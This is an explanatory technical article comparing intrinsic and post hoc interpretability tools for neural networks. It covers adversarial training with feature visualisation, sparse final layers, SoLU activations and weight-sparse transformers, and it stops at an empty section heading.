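# Intrinsic and post hoc interpretability tools: how they differ and how they combine

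## What separates the two kinds of tool, and why they can be used together

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can understand, what a neural network computes. Researchers use *intrinsic* tools to change a network's design or training so that the network is easier to understand, and *post hoc* tools to study a network after training.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. A layer's activations form a vector. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the network's input.

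Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones and adjusts them to lower a quantity called the training loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones:

L(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over the training examples (x, y)

Here θ is all the weights together, f_θ(x) is the network's output on the input x, y is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for a single mistake. L does not depend on whether a person could follow the computation, and ordinary training mostly produces networks that are hard to follow. For instance, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features of the input. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and any one-line description of it is likely to be wrong or incomplete.

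### Before, during and after training

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works and divided the tools in them by when they act. It defines intrinsic techniques as those that train a model to be easier to study or to come with a natural interpretation, and post hoc techniques as those that aim to interpret a model after training. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, repeated the distinction in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of posts for AI safety researchers. He broadened the intrinsic category slightly to include tools that act before training, such as the choice of an architecture.

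An intrinsic tool can change the function f, the examples (x, y) or the loss. A common way to change the loss is to add a term that penalises hard-to-read networks, giving L(θ) + λR(θ), where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for readability. A post hoc tool changes none of these and leaves the existing weights as they are.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) places intrinsic methods before training, developmental methods during it, and post hoc methods after it. This scheme is closer to a two-way division than it appears, because the timing reflects whether a tool alters the network or only reads it. Developmental researchers study how structures form during training, and they need not steer it. For example, they can run the same probe on a half-trained network as on a finished one. Purely observational developmental work therefore belongs with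 the tools that only read the network.

The commonest tools of each kind do the following.

| Tool | Kind | What it changes or measures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Intrinsic | Changes the training data: the network learns from inputs with small alterations that make it fail |
| Sparsity | Intrinsic | Changes the connections: training or pruning leaves most weights at zero |
| Modularity | Intrinsic | Changes the architecture: separate groups of neurons specialise in separate parts of the task |
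| Concept bottleneck | Intrinsic | Changes one layer: each unit has to predict a concept that people named in advance |
| Prototype network | Intrinsic | Changes the final step: the network classifies an input by its likeness to learned examples |
| Probe | Post hoc | Measures whether activations carry a given piece of information |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Post hoc | Measures which few directions, out of a large learned set, add up to a layer's activations |
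| Attribution | Post hoc | Measures how much each input or internal part contributed to an output |
| Ablation | Post hoc | Measures what changes when part of the computation is missing |
| Feature visualisation | Post hoc | Measures what a neuron responds to, by constructing an input that strongly activates it |
| Circuit analysis | Post hoc | Measures how a small set of connected units carries out one task |

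All of these except the SAE appear in the 2022 survey. SAEs came slightly later, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates their use on models with billions of weights to mid-2024.

Probes are one of four post hoc tools that come up often. To fit a probe, a researcher collects inputs that differ in some property (such as sentences in the past and the present tense), records their activations at a chosen layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the property from those activations. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about the property. Räuker and colleagues warn against concluding much more than this, because a probe that is too simple can miss information that the layer holds, and a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information.

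An SAE is a response to polysemantic neurons. It is a second network, which takes an activation vector a and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and z has many more entries than a. Training pushes â towards a while a penalty keeps nearly all of z at zero, so each activation vector comes out as a sum of a few columns of W_dec. The hope, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, is that each of those directions corresponds to a single concept. Since â never quite equals a, the researcher is always reading an approximation. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count that gap against the method.

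The simplest form of attribution scores each input number x_i by the derivative ∂f/∂x_i, on the idea that a number matters if a small change in it would change the output a lot. The derivative describes a straight-line approximation of the network around one input, so the scores are only as good as that approximation, and they give no direct causal explanation.

Ablation gives causal evidence because the researcher intervenes on the model. If only one neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, setting it to zero should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. However, the effect of removing a neuron can depend on which other neurons are still in place.

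### The argument for compatibility

The case for using the two kinds of tool together needs no experiment. It goes like this:

1. Training is a procedure that turns data into weights. Write it θ = T(data). An intrinsic tool replaces T with a different procedure T′, which also returns weights.
2. A post hoc tool takes finished weights and an input and computes a reading, E(θ, x). The reading might be a score for every pixel, a list of active SAE features or the drop in accuracy after an ablation.
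3. The history of θ does not enter into E. Two identical sets of weights give identical readings, whatever procedure produced them.
4. So anyone who can compute E on the output of T can also compute it on the output of T′, provided that E accepts the architecture.

Step 2 takes more work than it appears to. A researcher has to train a probe or an SAE on a dataset of activations from the particular network under study, and the result is of little use on a network with different weights. Changing T therefore means fitting E again. This doesn't undermine the argument, which is only that the two can be used together, however much work that takes.

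Casper writes that "almost no pairs of intrinsic and post hoc tools conflict", as part of a wider case for using a toolbox of methods over any single best one. The survey he co-wrote with Räuker and colleagues made nearly the same claim a year earlier. Neither text presents it as an experimental finding. The survey cites a couple of useful synergies, but Räuker and colleagues knew of no work that studied interactions between tools thoroughly, and in 2023 Casper still found very little. He attributed this largely to the lack of popular benchmarks, and added that AI safety researchers worked surprisingly little on intrinsic tools. Intrinsic tools still get less attention in at least one area, research on what language models know about syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of that research, sorts 140 mechanistic papers by phase, and post hoc analysis of fully trained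 models clearly dominates.

The word "almost" reflects the proviso in step 4. Post hoc tools depend on assumptions about the network, and an intrinsic tool can break them. Some require the network to be differentiable, and others require the input to be tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For example, Codebook Features replaces a layer's activations with a combination of vectors chosen from a fixed-size learned list. Choosing vectors is an all-or-nothing step with no useful derivative, so plain gradient attribution needs a workaround there, but a probe can be used on the same layer without one.

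Post hoc tools are harder to apply when an intrinsic tool changes a model's architecture than when it changes only the loss or the data. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation, a form of attribution, passes a relevance score backwards from the output to the input while keeping the total constant. It uses a separate rule for each type of layer, so a new type of layer needs a new rule. *MambaLRP* (2024) supplied such rules for Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested whether three findings from work on transformers also held in Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. One of these findings concerned probes that recover a right answer the model has learned not to give. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. An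 intrinsic tool that keeps the standard architecture and changes only the loss or the data, as adversarial training does, avoids nearly all of these difficulties.

T′(data) is a different network from T(data). Retraining a deployed model to be more readable and then studying the result therefore can't establish what the original model is doing, because the new network may do the task another way. Only people who control training and are willing to use the resulting network can combine the tools.

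### What the argument leaves open

Suppose T is a procedure that returns its random starting weights and stops. Steps 1 to 4 still hold, and E still runs on the network and returns a reading, even though the network has learned nothing. Compatibility therefore doesn't guarantee that the reading is informative.

Researchers have run this check on most of the popular tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) recounts the best-known case, a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues of saliency maps, which show attribution scores as a heat map over an image. Many aspects of the maps stayed the same when the model and the labels in its training data were randomised. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem for SAEs. The metrics score how well a machine-written description of a feature matches the feature's activations.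 They did not separate trained networks from random ones, so a high score does not guarantee that an SAE has captured anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to attribution, probing and even causal analyses. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and standard statistics produced apparent signs of social emotion. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with an uncertainty attached, and testing it against definite alternatives.

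These results show that a plausible interpretation is weak evidence, but they don't show that the tools are worthless on trained networks. A random network may preserve structure that was already in its input data, and an SAE could correctly pick up that structure. Räuker and colleagues had already made the general point that interpretability tools produce hypotheses, which people keep mistaking for conclusions.

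An intrinsic tool may make one part of a model easier to interpret but not another. Sparse weights simplify the connections between neurons, but the evidence that sparsity helps in other ways is mixed. The same survey cites one study that found individual neurons no easier to interpret after pruning, another that found no evidence of improvement from sparse attention, and a compression study in which the remaining neurons did become more interpretable. Whether sparsity helps therefore depends on whether the post hoc tool is used to study connections or neurons.

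Two tools can also be redundant. Disentanglement tries to train a network so that each neuron represents one concept. Searching for concept directions in a finished network addresses the same problem after training. If disentanglement succeeded completely, adding the search would cause no conflict but would provide no further benefit.

### Other ways to draw the line

In their survey of intrinsic methods for language models, Gao and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of tool by what they call causal necessity, rather than by timing. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A concept bottleneck qualifies because changing one of its named concept units changes the network's answer. An SAE fitted to a finished network does not qualify, because removing it would not change the network's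 computation.

The two criteria agree on those cases and on most others, but they disagree on adversarial training. It is intrinsic by timing, and Räuker and colleagues list it as intrinsic because adversarially trained classifiers do better on several properties related to interpretability. However, the trained network has the same layers and unlabeled neurons as before, with different weights. Its computation includes no new component that a person could read, so the method does not seem to count as intrinsic by causal necessity. The only change relevant to interpretability is in how well other tools work on the network, which matters to anyone who wants to combine tools.

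Models that write out reasons for their answers are also hard to classify. The 2022 survey classifies them as intrinsic tools, though it notes that it is very unclear how accurately such explanations describe the model's decision. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, also call them intrinsic, but use a different test, which requires that the explanation form during the prediction and that the model rely on it. This test also concerns timing, but within a single prediction rather than in training. A justification that a model writes after giving its answer would seem to fail the requirement that the model rely on it.

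Some tools can be either intrinsic or post hoc, depending on when they are used. A layer that learns how relevant each input variable is would normally be part of a network from the start. In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa (2026) instead fitted such a layer after training, to the finished network's own outputs. He reports that it identified the relevant variables and kept the network's predictive power. An SAE is the standard example of a post hoc tool, but a method called CoCoMix uses one in pretraining. The language model learns to predict SAE-derived concepts along with the next token, and those predicted concepts feed back into its hidden states. B-cos language models are harder to classify. They are ordinary pretrained models that have been converted, through modified layers and further training, so that their computation yields more faithful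 explanations. The conversion takes place after the original training but involves training of its own.

Causal necessity also has a weakness as a definition, because every neuron that matters lies on the path of computation, and changing it changes the output. The definition therefore depends on the word "interpretable", and Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no accepted way to measure interpretability and that sparse features may remain polysemantic. A definition based on timing does not require judging interpretability. It is better for questions about combining the tools, because the argument that they are compatible depends only on timing. The path criterion is useful for distinguishing explanations that are part of the computation from those that are separate from it, which shows where an approximation can enter.

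### Two camps, and what they believe about faithfulness

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps that disagree about how to get a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the model computes. The intrinsic camp believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models need not perform worse. Cynthia Rudin, its best-known advocate, argues on these grounds against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. The post hoc camp believes that explaining a black box is hard but possible, and that black-box models will be more widely applicable. The paper calls the two frameworks incompatible.

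Critics find fault with both kinds of tool. They argue that intrinsic models are usually interpretable only in part. In older translation and classification models, for example, attention weights show how much each intermediate representation contributes, but not necessarily which words matter, as people had assumed, because a recurrent network has already mixed the words together in those representations. In post hoc work, critics see a cycle in which some researchers propose a method and others debunk it. Probes for linguistic properties seemed successful for a long time before researchers found that untrained models or randomised data could give equally high scores.

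Advocates of intrinsic interpretability have since taken a more careful position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) grants that post hoc methods can succeed in principle but argues that nothing guarantees they will, because standard training does not create variables that both explain the prediction and help produce it.

The two kinds of tool can be used together even though the two camps disagree about whether post hoc explanations of ordinary networks can be trusted. Neither position rules out running a post hoc tool on a network designed to be explained. If anything, the intrinsic camp's diagnosis is a reason to do so. If post hoc explanations are unreliable because training never gave the network readable parts, then training that supplies such parts should make the explanations better. Gao and colleagues suggest this, and add that post hoc tools can stress-test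 models that are supposed to be interpretable by design.

One of the "new paradigms" that Madsen and colleagues propose could produce the first of these benefits. A standard test of an attribution method is to erase the words it marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. But an ordinary network has rarely been trained on sentences with missing words, so the prediction may change because the input is unusual. Madsen and colleagues propose including partly erased inputs in training, which leaves the architecture the same and makes the erasure test measure something closer to importance. Researchers have done this with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. The paper presents the approach as an alternative to both intrinsic and post hoc methods. Classified by timing, though, it combines an intrinsic tool, the modified training, with a post hoc tool, the attribution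 method, and there is a specific reason to expect that one improves the other.

### Three questions for any combination

The general argument can't provide such a reason, so each pair of tools needs its own. For each pair, there are three things to find out.

Intrinsic and post hoc tools can usually be run together, except where a model's architecture prevents it. Combining them can also require extra work to refit probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

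Testing whether training a network to be interpretable improves a post hoc tool's reading requires using the same tool on that network and on an ordinary one. Otherwise, a good result might be due to the tool alone. The comparison also has to use a measure that a random network would fail, such as whether the reading lets someone predict what the network will do on new inputs or edit the network with the intended effect. It is not enough for the reading to look clearer to the person studying it.

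In their earlier survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out that post hoc methods often work on intrinsically interpretable models, and that agreement between the two can help to validate both. They also repeat other researchers' warning that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody verifies it. A post hoc tool can provide independent verification as long as T and E are separate procedures. They are not separate if the designer has put the tool's own reading into the training loss, and a good reading may then show only that the model was successfully optimised to produce it. A similar problem has occurred with explainers trained alongside the models they explain, which often encoded the prediction in the explanation.

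## Robust image classifiers read with feature visualisation

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect image classifiers from attack, and only later noticed that it made the classifiers easier to study. It is a good first case because nobody designed it to produce attractive explanations.

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ordinary training gives networks almost no protection against such changes. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 76.13% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.13% of the altered ones.

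### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with a worst-case one:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is a change to the image and ε is the largest change allowed. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most. It usually uses projected gradient descent, which computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if the change exceeds ε, and repeats. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Engstrom and colleagues took seven of these gradient steps before each weight update, which makes training much slower. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that training against such a multi-step attack makes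 networks resistant to it.

A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, shows what the procedure does to the weights. The classifier's score is the weighted sum of the features, and its margin is that score times the right label. A positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose that an image of class +1 has one strong feature with value 1 and weight 1, and 100 weak features, each with value 0.05 and weight 0.2. Then

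clean margin = 1 × 1 + 100 × (0.05 × 0.2) = 2

Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to 0.1. The best attack pushes each feature against the sign of its weight, which costs the classifier 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights:

worst-case margin = 2 − 0.1 × (1 + 100 × 0.2) = 2 − 0.1 × 21 = −0.1

The classifier now misclassifies the image. Setting all the weak weights to zero lowers the clean margin to 1 but raises the worst-case margin to 0.9. Each weak feature had been adding 0.01 to the clean margin but letting the attacker subtract 0.02, so a classifier that will be attacked does better without these features.

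Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a result of this kind for a similar artificial dataset. Their rule of thumb is that a feature helps against such an attacker only if its average correlation with the label is at least ε. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training cut the sum of its absolute weights from 41.08 to 13.69 and raised its test accuracy under attack from 14.95% to 74.65%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 92.10% to 70.05%.

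Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. It must in the artificial dataset, where any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 19% under attack if the strong feature is right 95% of the time. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic, because very similar images from different classes are too rare in real image benchmarks to force it. Even if that is right, the robust networks studied for interpretability were less accurate than standard ones.

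### Gradient ascent on the input

Feature visualisation also computes derivatives with respect to the pixels, but uses them to build an image that strongly activates a neuron. The researcher picks a neuron with activation a_i, starts from a photograph or random noise, and repeats the step

x ← x + η ∂a_i/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

In the linear example, the derivative of the score is the list of weights. With the original weights, the 100 weak features make up four-fifths of the derivative's squared length, so gradient ascent mostly adds a faint pattern spread over all of them. With the weak weights set to zero, gradient ascent changes only the strong feature. In a photograph, the weak features might be fine pixel textures that people never notice. A deep network isn't linear, and its derivatives differ from image to image, so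 the example gives a reason to expect clearer pictures but doesn't prove that they will appear.

Engstrom and colleagues trained robust and ordinary ResNet-50s, then used plain gradient ascent to change images so that they activated chosen neurons in the last layer before the output more strongly. The robust network's images showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, while the ordinary network's images tended to look meaningless, and many still resembled the starting image. In the robust network, a given neuron produced the same pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test images that activated the neuron most.

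Before this, researchers had mostly improved the pictures by regularising them, for example by penalising fine-grained noise or by randomly shifting and rotating the image during the ascent. This helps somewhat, but it builds in an assumption about what a good picture looks like, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network. Adversarial training makes this regularisation unnecessary. That seems a more solid benefit than better-looking pictures, because it removes a known source of error from the post hoc tool.

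Tsipras and colleagues had earlier compared robust and ordinary networks on three image datasets using a simpler method, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. The derivatives followed edges and other visible parts of the object in robust networks but looked like noise in ordinary ones. They only scaled and clipped the values, and described the experiments as only exploratory.

Robust training reduced the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' networks substantially on ImageNet and less on Restricted ImageNet, which groups related classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

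| ResNet-50 | Data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Restricted ImageNet | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust | Restricted ImageNet | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| Ordinary | ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust | ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |

At least 18% of the ImageNet test set must consist of images that the ordinary network classifies correctly and the robust network gets wrong. Visualising the robust network's neurons therefore teaches us about a noticeably different classifier.

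### Natural-looking gradients

There is a reason to be suspicious of the pictures. For a small ε, measured as ordinary distance, the worst-case loss is roughly

ℓ + ε‖∂ℓ/∂x‖

so adversarial training acts like a penalty on the size of the loss's derivatives with respect to the pixels. Feature visualisation follows derivatives with respect to the same pixels. Nobody has put the pictures themselves into the training loss, but the intrinsic tool and the post hoc tool are less separate than they first appear. Tsipras and colleagues mention earlier work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised the derivatives directly and also got readings that made more sense to people.

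Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the natural look without appealing to human-like concepts. Natural photographs occupy a small region, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrangements. If a network is more robust to changes that lead out of this region than to changes within it, its gradients lie approximately along the region and therefore look like parts of photographs. Srinivas and Bordt confirmed this for networks trained in three ways, including with a simple gradient penalty. They also found that robustness can be excessive. On this account, a natural-looking gradient mainly shows which changes the network ignores. However, they also showed that a theoretically optimal classifier has the same property, so the effect is not merely cosmetic.

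Another experiment by Engstrom and colleagues supports the view that the representation itself changes. They altered one photograph to make its activations in the last layer before the output match those of a photograph of something else. The ordinary network's activations came very close while the image still looked like the original, but the robust network's came close only after an alteration far larger than any used in training, by which point the image resembled the second photograph. So images that the robust network represents in nearly the same way also tend to look alike to people, which is desirable if people are to recognise its features.

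### Can people predict what the network will do?

None of these studies asked people to predict what a network would do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) gave participants synthetic images made by a popular visualisation method and asked them to predict activations in a convolutional image network. They were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the images carry information. But participants were more accurate, faster and more confident when they saw real photographs that strongly activated the same feature. The experiment didn't compare ways of training a network, but it suggests that anyone who claims a benefit for visualisation should compare it with looking through the dataset.

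*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared networks using a similar experiment. Neither scaling up the model or dataset nor changing the architecture or training scheme improved people's understanding of individual units. If adversarial training helps people predict how single neurons respond, it would be an exception to this pattern.

The most informative result comes from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, who changed how many neurons a person has to look at. The final layer of a ResNet-50 computes each class's score as a weighted sum of 2,048 activations. Wong and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and refitted this layer with the elastic net, a standard statistical method that adds the penalty

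λ[(1 − α)‖β‖₂²/2 + α‖β‖₁]

to the fitting error, where β is the layer's weights. The second term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and λ sets how strongly. On an ordinary ImageNet network this cost less than two points of accuracy (74.03% to 72.24%), and they found that an accurate layer could use as few as about 20 activations per class.

This is an unusual intrinsic tool because it trains one layer after the others are finished. The sparse layer replaces the original one and makes the predictions, so it is part of the classifier and not an approximation of it.

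Wong and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for their prediction study because visualisations of ordinary networks are often hard to understand. Online workers saw pictures of five of the neurons that counted towards an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the classifier would match most strongly to that class. They chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary dense layer, compared with 33% for guessing.

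Both versions used the same adversarially trained network, so the difference measures the effect of the sparse layer, not of robust training. Workers with the dense layer did barely better than chance, even though their pictures also came from a robust network, probably because five neurons make up too little of a dense layer's decision. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted activations per class in their robust ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell from 61.23% to 28.99% with the dense layer and from 59.99% to 45.82% with the sparse one. Clear pictures of individual neurons seem to be of little use for prediction unless a few neurons also account for most of the decision.

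### Using the remaining features to debug a model

Wong and colleagues also used the sparse layer to look for the causes of mistakes. In the robust network, 26% of the misclassifications (5,673 images) could each be corrected by setting a single neuron's activation to zero. They showed workers some of these images next to a visualisation of the responsible neuron, without giving either label. The workers judged that the pattern was present in the image about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen neuron, which shows that people could recognise what had activated the responsible neuron. In one case, red tips had contributed to a mistake involving maracas, which suggests adding pictures of maracas without red tips to the training data.

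The same approach worked on BERT, an older language model, with LIME as the post hoc tool. LIME fits a simple local model to estimate how much each word contributes to an activation, and Wong and colleagues collected the top words into word clouds. One of their models was a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as toxic. The word clouds suggested that the retraining had overcorrected, so that the model counted these mentions as evidence that a comment was harmless. To test this, they added the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse version of the model had correctly marked as toxic, which changed its answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time.

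The original model, with its dense layer, also classified 62.2% of these altered comments as non-toxic. So the problem found by reading the simplified model also existed in the model people had been using.

### Newer evidence on vision models

Superposition is a leading candidate explanation for the link between robustness and readability. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that an attacker can exploit this overlap by slightly activating many unrelated features whose small effects on the target add up, much as the 100 weak features did in the linear example. If adversarial training reduces the overlap, it should also make individual neurons easier to read.

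Gorton and Lewis first tested this on toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They could measure superposition exactly in these models, and adversarial training reduced it. In ResNet18 image classifiers they had to measure it indirectly, by fitting SAEs to networks trained against attacks of different strengths. At a given level of sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. This is evidence that robust training helps SAEs, a second post hoc tool, to work well, but low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE's directions correspond to anything a person would recognise.

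Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model to find out which features disappear. The data contained 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to a fifth of their size. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, even where an ordinary model kept all 100. This is not very surprising because, judging by the published settings, the attack could move an input by roughly 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The result also suggests that SAEs may do better on real robust networks partly because those networks represent less and are therefore easier to reconstruct.

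For vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, the evidence is different. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) repeated an earlier study of a smoothing method and supported its claim that explanations of the resulting models stay stable under attack. Stable explanations are useful but can still be wrong. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the internal workings of vision models as understudied, especially in relation to fine-tuning and robustness. Elimadi also leaves open whether less superposition in real robust networks makes them meaningfully easier to interpret.

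## Sparse transformers read with neuron and circuit analysis

Superposition is the usual explanation for why language models are hard to read, and it is also the leading explanation for why robust image classifiers are easier to read. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to reduce it by changing the network. Anthropic changed the activation function in some layers, and OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each group applied the same post hoc tool to its modified network and an ordinary one, so we can see what the change contributed.

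### What a transformer does

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text. It keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token so far, and the vector's entries are called channels. Two types of layer alternate, each reading from these vectors and adding to them.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token. To update token i, the head compares its query with the key of each token j up to that point and averages the values accordingly:

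w_ij ∝ exp(q_i · k_j), output_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

The weights w_ij add up to 1, so a head mostly copies the values of the tokens whose keys best match the query.

MLP layers work on one token at a time. Each neuron reads from the channels and adds its result back to them. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

To trace a computation through these layers, a researcher has to know what each activation represents. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. A line of the program makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables represent. Polysemantic neurons make tracing harder. If a neuron responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars, a connection from it could be passing on any of the three. Elhage and colleagues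 found such neurons especially common in language models. SAEs are used to find more interpretable units after training, whereas the two methods below are meant to make the neurons themselves more interpretable.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

The Anthropic researchers replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

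Here x is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The softmax entries add up to 1, so a larger entry for one neuron leaves less for the others.

If a layer of four neurons receives the input (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's share is 54.6/57.6, or 0.95, because exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1. That neuron keeps about 3.8 of its 4. With the input (4, 4, 0, 0), the first two neurons each get a share of 0.49 and keep about 2.0. With (1, 1, 1, 1), every neuron keeps only 0.25. A feature spread over several neurons therefore shrinks, while one that occupies a single neuron passes through almost unchanged. This pushes training toward putting each important feature on its own neuron.

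To test whether it did, Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, at five sizes from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion weights). Their post hoc tool was human rating. A rater spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The raters, who were some of the paper's authors, rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from.

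In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons with 60 in each group, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

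SoLU also helped with exploratory work. Despite considerable effort, the same researchers had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layers of ordinary models. In SoLU models, they found many neurons in early layers that they could describe, including separate ones for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

### What layer normalisation let through

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU made them perform like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

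Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation, which removes any difference in overall scale. For example, SoLU turns the input (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and layer normalisation then turns both outputs into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature that SoLU suppressed for being spread across neurons can therefore return to full strength after layer normalisation, as long as no feature with its own neuron is active at the same time.

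The raters had looked at activations before the normalisation, where the spread-out features are small and easy to overlook. To see what the normalisation restored, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted the apparent role of one neuron, which seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated passages were much more common among the weak activations after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was not blind, so this evidence is informal, but it is what we would expect if the model were still using superposition in the small activations. Elhage and colleagues concluded that some features had probably become harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations might wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

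Part of the improvement in ratings came from the extra normalisation. A 16-layer model with the normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

In a note added after publication, the researchers also said they had become more pessimistic about the ratings. The passages that activate a neuron most strongly show only what it responds to when it is very active. They had hoped these passages would be a good guide to the neuron's general behaviour, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. SoLU made neurons look clearer on a quick inspection, but it isn't known how many of them really have one meaning.

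### Holding most of the weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the first author of the survey of intrinsic methods for language models.) They trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Each training step went as follows:

1. The optimiser updates all the weights in the normal way, including those that are currently zero.
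2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

A weight set to zero can come back if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights, and the number kept falls over the first half, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also held about three-quarters of the activations at zero, which helped a little more.

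Sparse transformers can be much wider than a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the aim as having many more neurons but only a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. A neuron with so few connections can't easily read a concept that is spread over hundreds of channels, which leaves less room for superposition to develop in training.

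### Pruning down to one task

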